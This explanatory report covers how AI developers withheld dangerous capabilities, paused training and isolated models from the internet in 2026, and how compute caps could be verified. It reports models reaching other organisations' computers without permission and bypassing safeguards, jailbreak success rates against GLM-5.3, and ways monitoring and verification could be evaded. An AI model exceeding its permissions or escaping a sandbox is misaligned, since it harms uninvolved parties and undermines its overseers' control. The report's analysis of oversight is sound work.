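In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It announced the tool only in March 2024, when it gave a few partners access and declined to release it widely, citing the danger of impersonation in an election year. It was still withholding the tool a year later. OpenAI has since offered custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent, but it does not appear to have released the tool to everyone.

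OpenAI's decision to withhold voice cloning did little to keep it from people who wanted to abuse it. The start-up ElevenLabs had offered voice cloning since January 2023, and another start-up, Coqui, published a downloadable model that autumn. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Security researchers traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software. OpenAI was able to wait because it sold a set of ready-made voices produced with the same engine.

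When OpenAI let ChatGPT's users upload photographs in September 2023, it similarly trained the model not to name people from their faces, mainly to protect their privacy. Its safety reports show that it continued to test later models for this refusal. Google had made the same choice by 2011, when its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built a tool for recognising faces and decided to withhold it.

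By 2023, though, anyone could use PimEyes, a search engine for faces, and programmers had been sharing free face-matching software for years. This software can name strangers only with a large collection of labelled photographs. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do far more damage than a lone programmer, so its refusal may protect people even when the technique is public.

### Models that can break into computers

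Anthropic first had what it calls Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to an October post by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In April it announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, calls it the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company expected other models to gain this ability soon. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected defenders so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did.

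In June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, Anthropic released the related Fable 5 to everyone. Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The new safeguards only partly ended this restraint. Organisations still had to register with Anthropic to use its best model for hacking, and OpenAI had a similar requirement, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

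OpenAI was close behind with GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, says that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both made exceptionally large jumps in hacking ability in April. Open-weight models took longer to follow. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside security partners tested the model during that time, and Z.ai then let anyone download the weights.

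The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

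OpenAI partly restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while approved organisations can use more of the model's abilities. No open-weight model is known to match it. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, according to The Straits Times, though the two models' tests were not identical.

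### The releases postponed in autumn 2026

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had withheld voice cloning because of what people might do with it. Its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra, unlike in the earlier cases, was what the model might do on its own. Approving only trustworthy customers gives less protection against that danger, since a trustworthy customer's agent can still exceed its instructions. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had announced no new release date by the end of November.

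Anthropic disclosed its own hold on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

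Some headlines confused this hold with a six-week delay in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* distinguishes the two. The hold on releases has no published start date and no deadline, and it ends when Anthropic decides its classifiers are good enough.

The hold also did not cover everything. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had updated its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the latest updates came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The post also criticizes the training delay because nobody outside Anthropic can check its dates. Outsiders cannot check the release hold either, because only Anthropic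 knows which models it would otherwise have launched.

### The three intervals compared

| Capability | Restraint began | Same company's general release | Comparable rival | Comparable open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | February 2019 | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | About 6 months by Amodei's account; 9–12 after training | 6–9 months (ChatGPT) | About 15 months (Meta's Llama 2) |
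| OpenAI's voice cloning | Late 2022 | None known; approved customers only | A few months | About a year |
| Naming people in photographs (OpenAI) | September 2023 | None known | Already available | Matching software already available |
| Mythos-class hacking ability | February 2026 | 4 months, with safeguards | About 2 months | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3's weights | August 2026 | 2 weeks | Already existed, with restrictions | 2 weeks, from Z.ai itself |
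| GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions | September 2026 | None after 3 months; approved organisations only | No clear match | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | None after 2 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's newest models | Undisclosed | None by 30 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Whether two systems are comparable is partly a matter of judgement, especially for the early chatbots, which researchers tested less thoroughly than they now test hacking ability. Still, in most of the older cases a rival or an outside copy arrived before the company's own general release, and companies that withheld a capability alone seldom kept it unavailable for long.

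The longest-lasting restraints each cover one function of a product the company could still sell. ChatGPT's refusal to name strangers in photographs drives away few customers. Withholding a whole model costs a company much more. The holds on the first Claude and the Mythos class ended within about a year, while those on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's newest models are still in force but too recent to compare. This fits the erosion argument's claim that costly restrictions are under more pressure, but there are too few cases to establish it.

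No developer has said that it ended a restraint because it needed the money, and few would, but the commercial pressure is still visible. Amodei wrote in October that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. In November he said that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A four-month hold could therefore erase a company's entire lead.

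However, investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). According to the techtrenches post, index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

### Why the average is misleading

Four restraints with a known starting date have ended. Z.ai's lasted about two weeks, the hold on Mythos-class models four months, the one on the first Claude about six months by Amodei's account, and the one on GPT-2 nearly nine months. They lasted just under five months on average. This average excludes four restraints with no known end, on voice cloning, faces, Astra's hacking functions and GPT-6.1 Astra. Two of these are among the longest of all, so the average understates how long restraints last.

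Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually count each patient for as long as they were observed, and the same method works here.

1. At two weeks, one of the eight restraints ended, so 7/8, or 88%, continued.
2. The two restraints on Astra models are less than four months old, so they drop out of the later steps. Of the five others still in force at four months, one ended. The share continuing falls to 88% × 4/5 = 70%.
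3. At six months, one of the remaining four ended, which leaves 70% × 3/4 = 52.5%.
4. At nearly nine months, one of the remaining three ended, which leaves 52.5% × 2/3 = 35%.

The estimated median is nearly nine months, when the share still withheld falls below half. That is almost twice the average of the finished cases. This estimate doesn't depend on exactly how long the restrictions on voices and faces have lasted, since both continued well past nine months.

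This estimate counts the Mythos restraint as finished in June, although the public received only a version with safeguards against hacking. If the restraint instead lasts until everyone can use the full hacking ability, it had already run for more than nine months by the end of November. The share of restraints still in force after GPT-2's release would then be 52.5% instead of 35%, and the median would change from nine months to unknown. Neither figure deserves much weight, because reclassifying one case changes the result this much.

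The calculation omits restraints that companies never disclosed. OpenAI had Voice Engine for more than a year before it told the public, and Anthropic mentioned its hold on new models only after the hold had begun. If either company had stayed silent, its case would not be in the table. Some secret restraints may be very long, because a company that faces no outside scrutiny may see no reason to revisit a decision. Others may have ended after a few days.

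Companies also have a reason to publicise restraint, since it makes their products seem powerful and their managers responsible. A company that lacked the computers to serve a new model to everyone, for example, could describe the delay as caution. The table could therefore include delays that were not about safety.

### What a few months can buy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Government tests gave broadly similar results. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. The overall gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, but six months behind in general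 ability.

Suppose an open-weight model will match a company's model four months after the company could have released it. A six-week hold then delays public access to the capability by six weeks, but a nine-month hold delays it by only four months, because after that anyone can download an equivalent. One company therefore gains little by waiting longer than open models take to catch up, unless their developers wait too.

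Researchers usually measure the lag from the closed model's release, so a company that withholds a model makes the lag look shorter. GLM-5.3's weights came out about six months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, less than five months after it announced Mythos Preview, and less than three months after Fable 5. Withholding a model may also lengthen the true lag, since competitors can't train models on its answers. But if the company announces what the model can do, competitors learn that the ability is within reach.

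Those months were useful to defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The number that engineers had repaired before GLM-5.3 came out would be a better measure of what the restraint achieved, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not repaired.

The end of Z.ai's two-week hold was also more final than the others. A company that sells access to a model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, since people can remove the safeguards and run unmonitored copies.

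## Company pauses and the return of isolation in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training and testing for 11 days to several weeks, though no law required them to. Both also cut models in development off from the live internet. In most cases they acted after finding that such models had reached other organisations' computers without permission. Halting training can set a company back more than withholding a finished model, because it also delays the next model.

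### OpenAI's two pauses

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the other jobs one by one. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

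On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day, while researchers used smaller runs to check the company's safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI later explained that the pause did not stop all research, because some jobs resumed under stronger controls while others waited.

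Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety and that its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical level. That pledge may have contributed to the pause. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the two-week pause to late July, before the announcement about Astra, so the attack on Hugging Face probably mattered more. On the day OpenAI disclosed the pause, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

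The second pause followed another incident on 20 September and covered both training and running the most capable models. OpenAI said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap in its defences was closed and had tested them further. It resumed on 1 October. The date of the incident comes from OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The Tribune quotes OpenAI's longer post from the same day as putting the restart 11 days after the pause began, which fits that date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is almost certainly a slip.

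OpenAI decided for itself when each pause should end. Before the October restart, it had teams of its own AI agents search for weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found some in almost every service OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI says it made repairs and tightened its network restrictions. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. By contrast, when the American government suspends a laboratory's work with dangerous microbes, the government decides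 when the work may resume.

### An offline copy of the web

Before the September incident, OpenAI had already cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. It gave them an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages, where they could practise searching and using applications. After the second pause, it strengthened the barrier and kept the internet ban. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It plans to continue the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not described those safeguards.

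This partly reverses a decision from 2021, when Nakano and colleagues gave *WebGPT* live web access during training. OpenAI now requires a safety case, a structured argument that training can proceed securely, which includes the results of attacks on OpenAI's own defences. This resembles the rising burden of proof that Nakano and colleagues recommended, but OpenAI still judges whether the case is good enough.

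The saved web pages made isolation easier, much as new coolants made it easier to give up CFCs. The other precautions were still burdensome. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company with a fixed number of chips would therefore have about 17% less computing for the work itself (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

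The monitoring system can also lead to much shorter pauses. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By OpenAI's account, people have to carry out this pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic.

OpenAI has not isolated its products. Its models power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research differs from customer use because models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also calls for sandboxes during research but emphasises protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This distinction is reasonable,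 but it is also the profitable one, since few customers would pay for a web agent that couldn't reach the web. The policy alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Anthropic's halts and its six-week delay

Anthropic disclosed its own halts on 31 August. It had stopped hacking tests of unreleased models by outsiders and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

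These halts also affected products. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune reported.

On 9 October Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations. The restrictions will stay until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every previously reported case. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the tools would work against behaviour nobody has seen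 yet.

The next delay had a different cause. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said no particular incident or concern had prompted this, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay beyond six weeks if it was not satisfied by January.

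Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, as techtrenches.dev points out. The blog's author complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership, but accepts that the company probably did postpone something. The prospectus also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in one can bring legal penalties.

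Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. That decision could be difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful.

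| What the company restricted | Trigger | Length | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | July attack; concern about Astra | 2 weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | The same | Still on hold on 18 August | Evidence from smaller runs |
| OpenAI: training and running its most capable models | September incident | 11 days | Gap closed and defences tested again |
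| OpenAI: live internet access during training | Incidents from July onwards | Still in force in late October | Better safeguards, not specified |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks, longer for some | Manual review or better monitoring |
| Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations | Incidents found in a wider review | No end date | Safeguards that Anthropic considers reliable |
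| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | None | At least 6 weeks | Progress that satisfies Anthropic |
| Anthropic: new models' work on their successors | None | 14 days per model | The 14 days end |

### The case for connecting tests to the internet

While developers were tightening isolation in August, some security specialists wanted to loosen it for testing. Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that some AI models may need controlled access to realistic online settings, including the internet, so that testers can properly measure what the models can do. Without that access, a developer might release a model that seemed harmless only because the test was artificial.

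Irregular has a stake in this argument because it sells such tests, and its configuration mistakes had let models reach the internet during some of them, as TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) pointed out. Those mistakes might look less serious if connected tests became normal. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that models were already being tested on the internet, deliberately or not, and said "We can't put this genie back in the box". His firm can expect more business if customers believe isolation has failed.

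The reason for keeping tests offline is that a connected model can harm people who never agreed to take part. The danger remains even when testers grant internet access on purpose, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in one of the outside tests that OpenAI later disclosed as incidents. AI developers also have commercial reasons to prefer isolation. Another attack on a stranger's computers could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and an isolated test, being less realistic, might make their products look safer than they are.

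Some people who had worked on these systems doubted that isolation was practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the added safety would justify the burden on a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). In September an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that people kept telling him to just disconnect the models. He said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments and that the work requires many different tools, but he still considered the problem solvable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

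OpenAI's experience showed that a developer can train leading models on stored web pages, at least for a while. It doesn't refute Adler, because OpenAI did not physically separate its data centres. It is less clear whether stored pages are enough for testing, because a copy of the web can't fully reproduce how real websites and their owners respond to an attack. OpenAI's phrase "most evaluation" allows some of the connected tests that Lahav wants. Even if such an exception is sensible, it could grow, as the one for feedstocks did under the Montreal Protocol.

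### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Months before any of these halts, Anthropic had weakened its main written promise to pause. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic still expected to delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but no longer promised to do so if competitors were close behind.

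Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company's pause doesn't make the world safer while everyone else continues. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts this logic but objects to what replaced the promise. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are sets of goals it grades itself on. According to the article, nothing in them could stop a release.

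Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race that Kaplan described. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Nobody can test that claim, but Kaplan's reasoning points towards a rule for all companies. In August, Anthropic itself called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

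This is the clearest case so far of what the erosion argument describes. Anthropic made a demanding promise. When competitors caught up, it cited this as its reason for withdrawing the promise, less than two and a half years after making it. Yet nine months later it delayed its next model without having promised to, so it was still restraining itself despite its weaker written commitments.

### Weeks of restraint, mostly out of customers' sight

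People who expect restrictions to erode can point out how short the pauses were. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, less than a seventh of the six months that the 2023 open letter asked for. Anthropic's delay is longer, but METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

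They can also explain why isolation returned to training but not to products. Customers and other companies had come to depend on connected products, whereas few outsiders depended on a training run's internet connection, which OpenAI could replace with stored pages. The return of isolation refutes the stronger claim that developers never restore a restriction they have dropped. But it took public embarrassment to bring isolation back, and a company that wants to avoid more embarrassment is partly protecting itself.

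Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident forced it. The delay also did not hurt the company's share price, which closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds did some of the buying.

Amodei thinks rivalry could even encourage restraint, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. The events of 2026 are only weak evidence for this. OpenAI announced its offline training two weeks after Anthropic extended its internet restrictions, but it had been training offline since before the September incident, and both companies had incidents of their own to respond to. Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing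 the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still far too weak to justify this acceleration.

Campaigners for a binding pause can use the same events to answer the claim that stopping is impractical. OpenAI halted its most important training twice and restarted it, with no sign that the company was in danger of collapse. Campaigners can also point out that each company chose when to start its pause, what to exempt and when it had done enough. Amodei's promise to stop if safe development proved impossible also leaves the decision to the company, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that point.

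Anthropic's restraint will face a harder test in January. If its security and alignment work is behind schedule when a competitor releases a better model, the company will have to either extend the delay and fall further behind or end the delay before the work is finished.

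## Can a cap on compute or capability be verified, and for how long?

If a treaty made every leading developer delay its next model, Anthropic might not have to choose in January between finishing its safety work and keeping up. But each company and government would want proof that the others had stopped too. Compute is the easiest thing to check because it comes from scarce, expensive machines, but developers need less of it every year to build an equally capable model.

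### Why chips are a chokepoint

Only a few companies can do each step in making an advanced AI chip. Engineers design it with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA. TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, using ASML's lithography machines for the most advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that keeps the chips supplied with data. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chipmakers can see much of their customers' designs, so they could help inspectors learn what each new chip can do.

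Training a leading model also takes far too many chips to fit in an ordinary building. Suppose a developer wants to use 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a reference, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, it needs about 32,500 H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone use up to about 23 megawatts, roughly as much as 19,000 American homes. Cooling and networking add more. A site like this needs a large grid connection and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

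The chokepoint is weakening, though. Engineers are getting better at distributed training, which links many smaller data centres to work as one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. But the number of chips to track keeps growing. China also has its own advanced chipmaker, SMIC, so ASML and TSMC may not remain indispensable. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have improved models by letting them work longer on each problem, so the size of a training run is a less reliable guide to what the finished model can do.

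### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's technical governance team, is the most detailed plan for using this chokepoint. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years.

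| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

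The top limit is lower than the amount of compute some developers have already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. The drafters chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would rather limit capability directly, but they treat compute as the best available substitute.

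The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. Someone cheating with a small, unregistered group of chips would therefore have to wait a long time or secretly link them to other chips.

Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

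Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. They would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Moving the chips into known buildings would make this easier, because other countries would know which data centres to disable.

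The drafters admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and propose getting there in stages, starting with transparency. They call their numbers guesses. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both America and China approved it. This could become a serious weakness, because the limits would probably have to fall every year.

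### What inspectors could detect

Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways to check such an agreement, assuming that a rich and technically skilled government was trying to cheat. The table gives their view of each method's readiness in November 2024.

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips leaving a data centre | Usable immediately if inspectors can enter |
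| Chips that report their own location | Chips moving to another region | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Repeating part of the declared work | False records of what the chips did | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Measuring power use and similar signs | Training disguised as other work | Probably unreliable against a government |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Large training runs spread across the groups | Needs only small changes to existing technology |
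| Secure processors attached to chips | Work that doesn't match its description | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Testing models inside secure hardware | A developer submitting the wrong model | Simple versions soon, but a government might defeat them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any kind of cheating | Long precedent in other fields |

Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places shows roughly where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server's message and the chip's reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key could put it in a different chip and fake the location.

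A data centre could show what its chips have been doing by keeping records and letting inspectors repeat some of the work. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. But even a small gap in the records can hide a lot of training. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 are left unexplained. At 40% of full speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half the draft agreement's limit, so a cheat could reach the limit in about two months.

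Scher and Thiergart find limiting connection speeds especially promising. Chips training a model together must exchange very large updates, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Suppose inspectors limit the connection out of a group of 128 chips to one megabyte a second. The group could still send about 250 four-kilobyte answers every second, but one 200-gigabyte training update would take more than two days, and a large training run needs many thousands of updates. Better distributed training methods could weaken this protection by making the updates smaller or less frequent.

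Most of these methods need years of development. A year after the survey, MIRI's drafters still considered remote checks immature and wanted inspectors inside the buildings. Inspectors can do much of what the missing technology would do, so governments that need an agreement quickly may not have to wait for it, provided they are willing to admit foreign inspectors.

None of the checks on declared chips would find chips that inspectors don't know about. Suppose the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them. The missing 100,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Governments would therefore need sales records, electricity data, spies and whistleblowers to find nearly every large group of chips at the start, and they will have more chips to find the longer they wait.

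### Why research is harder to restrict than training

Even perfect control of chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. For this reason, the draft agreement also restricts research, and Scher later studied how to enforce such restrictions.

The physical evidence is weak. Scher cites an earlier analysis of the technical innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that much computing power without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

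The other half of the innovations needed more computing power. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to build leading models would eventually have to test their ideas at a scale that inspectors might notice. The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance leading models.

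He lists 28 possible measures, though five of them would prevent or discourage forbidden research rather than verify compliance. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But the inspectors would need to know that the company had shown the AI all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. America's financial regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

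Some of the other measures are weaker or more troubling. Lie detectors are unreliable. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member state, but none ever has. Monitoring software on researchers' computers might work, but a democracy would have to decide whether to watch scientists this closely. Scher accepts that some of his ideas may prove undesirable.

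He expects a ban to work largely through the threat of punishment. He guesses informally that it would cut effort on leading AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. This is plausible for companies, which need investors and customers, but less so for a secret government project, whose staff would be breaking the ban on their own government's orders.

AI systems may soon do most of this research themselves. People could then monitor these systems more closely than human researchers without violating anyone's privacy, but they would also have to find them, and anyone can copy such a system and may be able to run it on a home computer.

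### A fixed cap allows more every year

The draft agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, after three years a company limited to 10^25 FLOP can match a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute (2.7 × 10^26 FLOP) at the start.

To hold capability constant, a government would have to cut the compute limit to a third of its level every year, or to a sixth if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

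| Years after the cap begins | Limit needed if efficiency triples yearly | Limit needed if it improves sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the faster rate, the original limit would buy 216 times as much after three years.

The number of chips that inspectors can safely ignore, 16 H100s in the draft agreement, falls too. If efficiency triples every year, one H100 could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

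Progress also comes in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. A similar discovery could make a cap far too loose before the next scheduled review.

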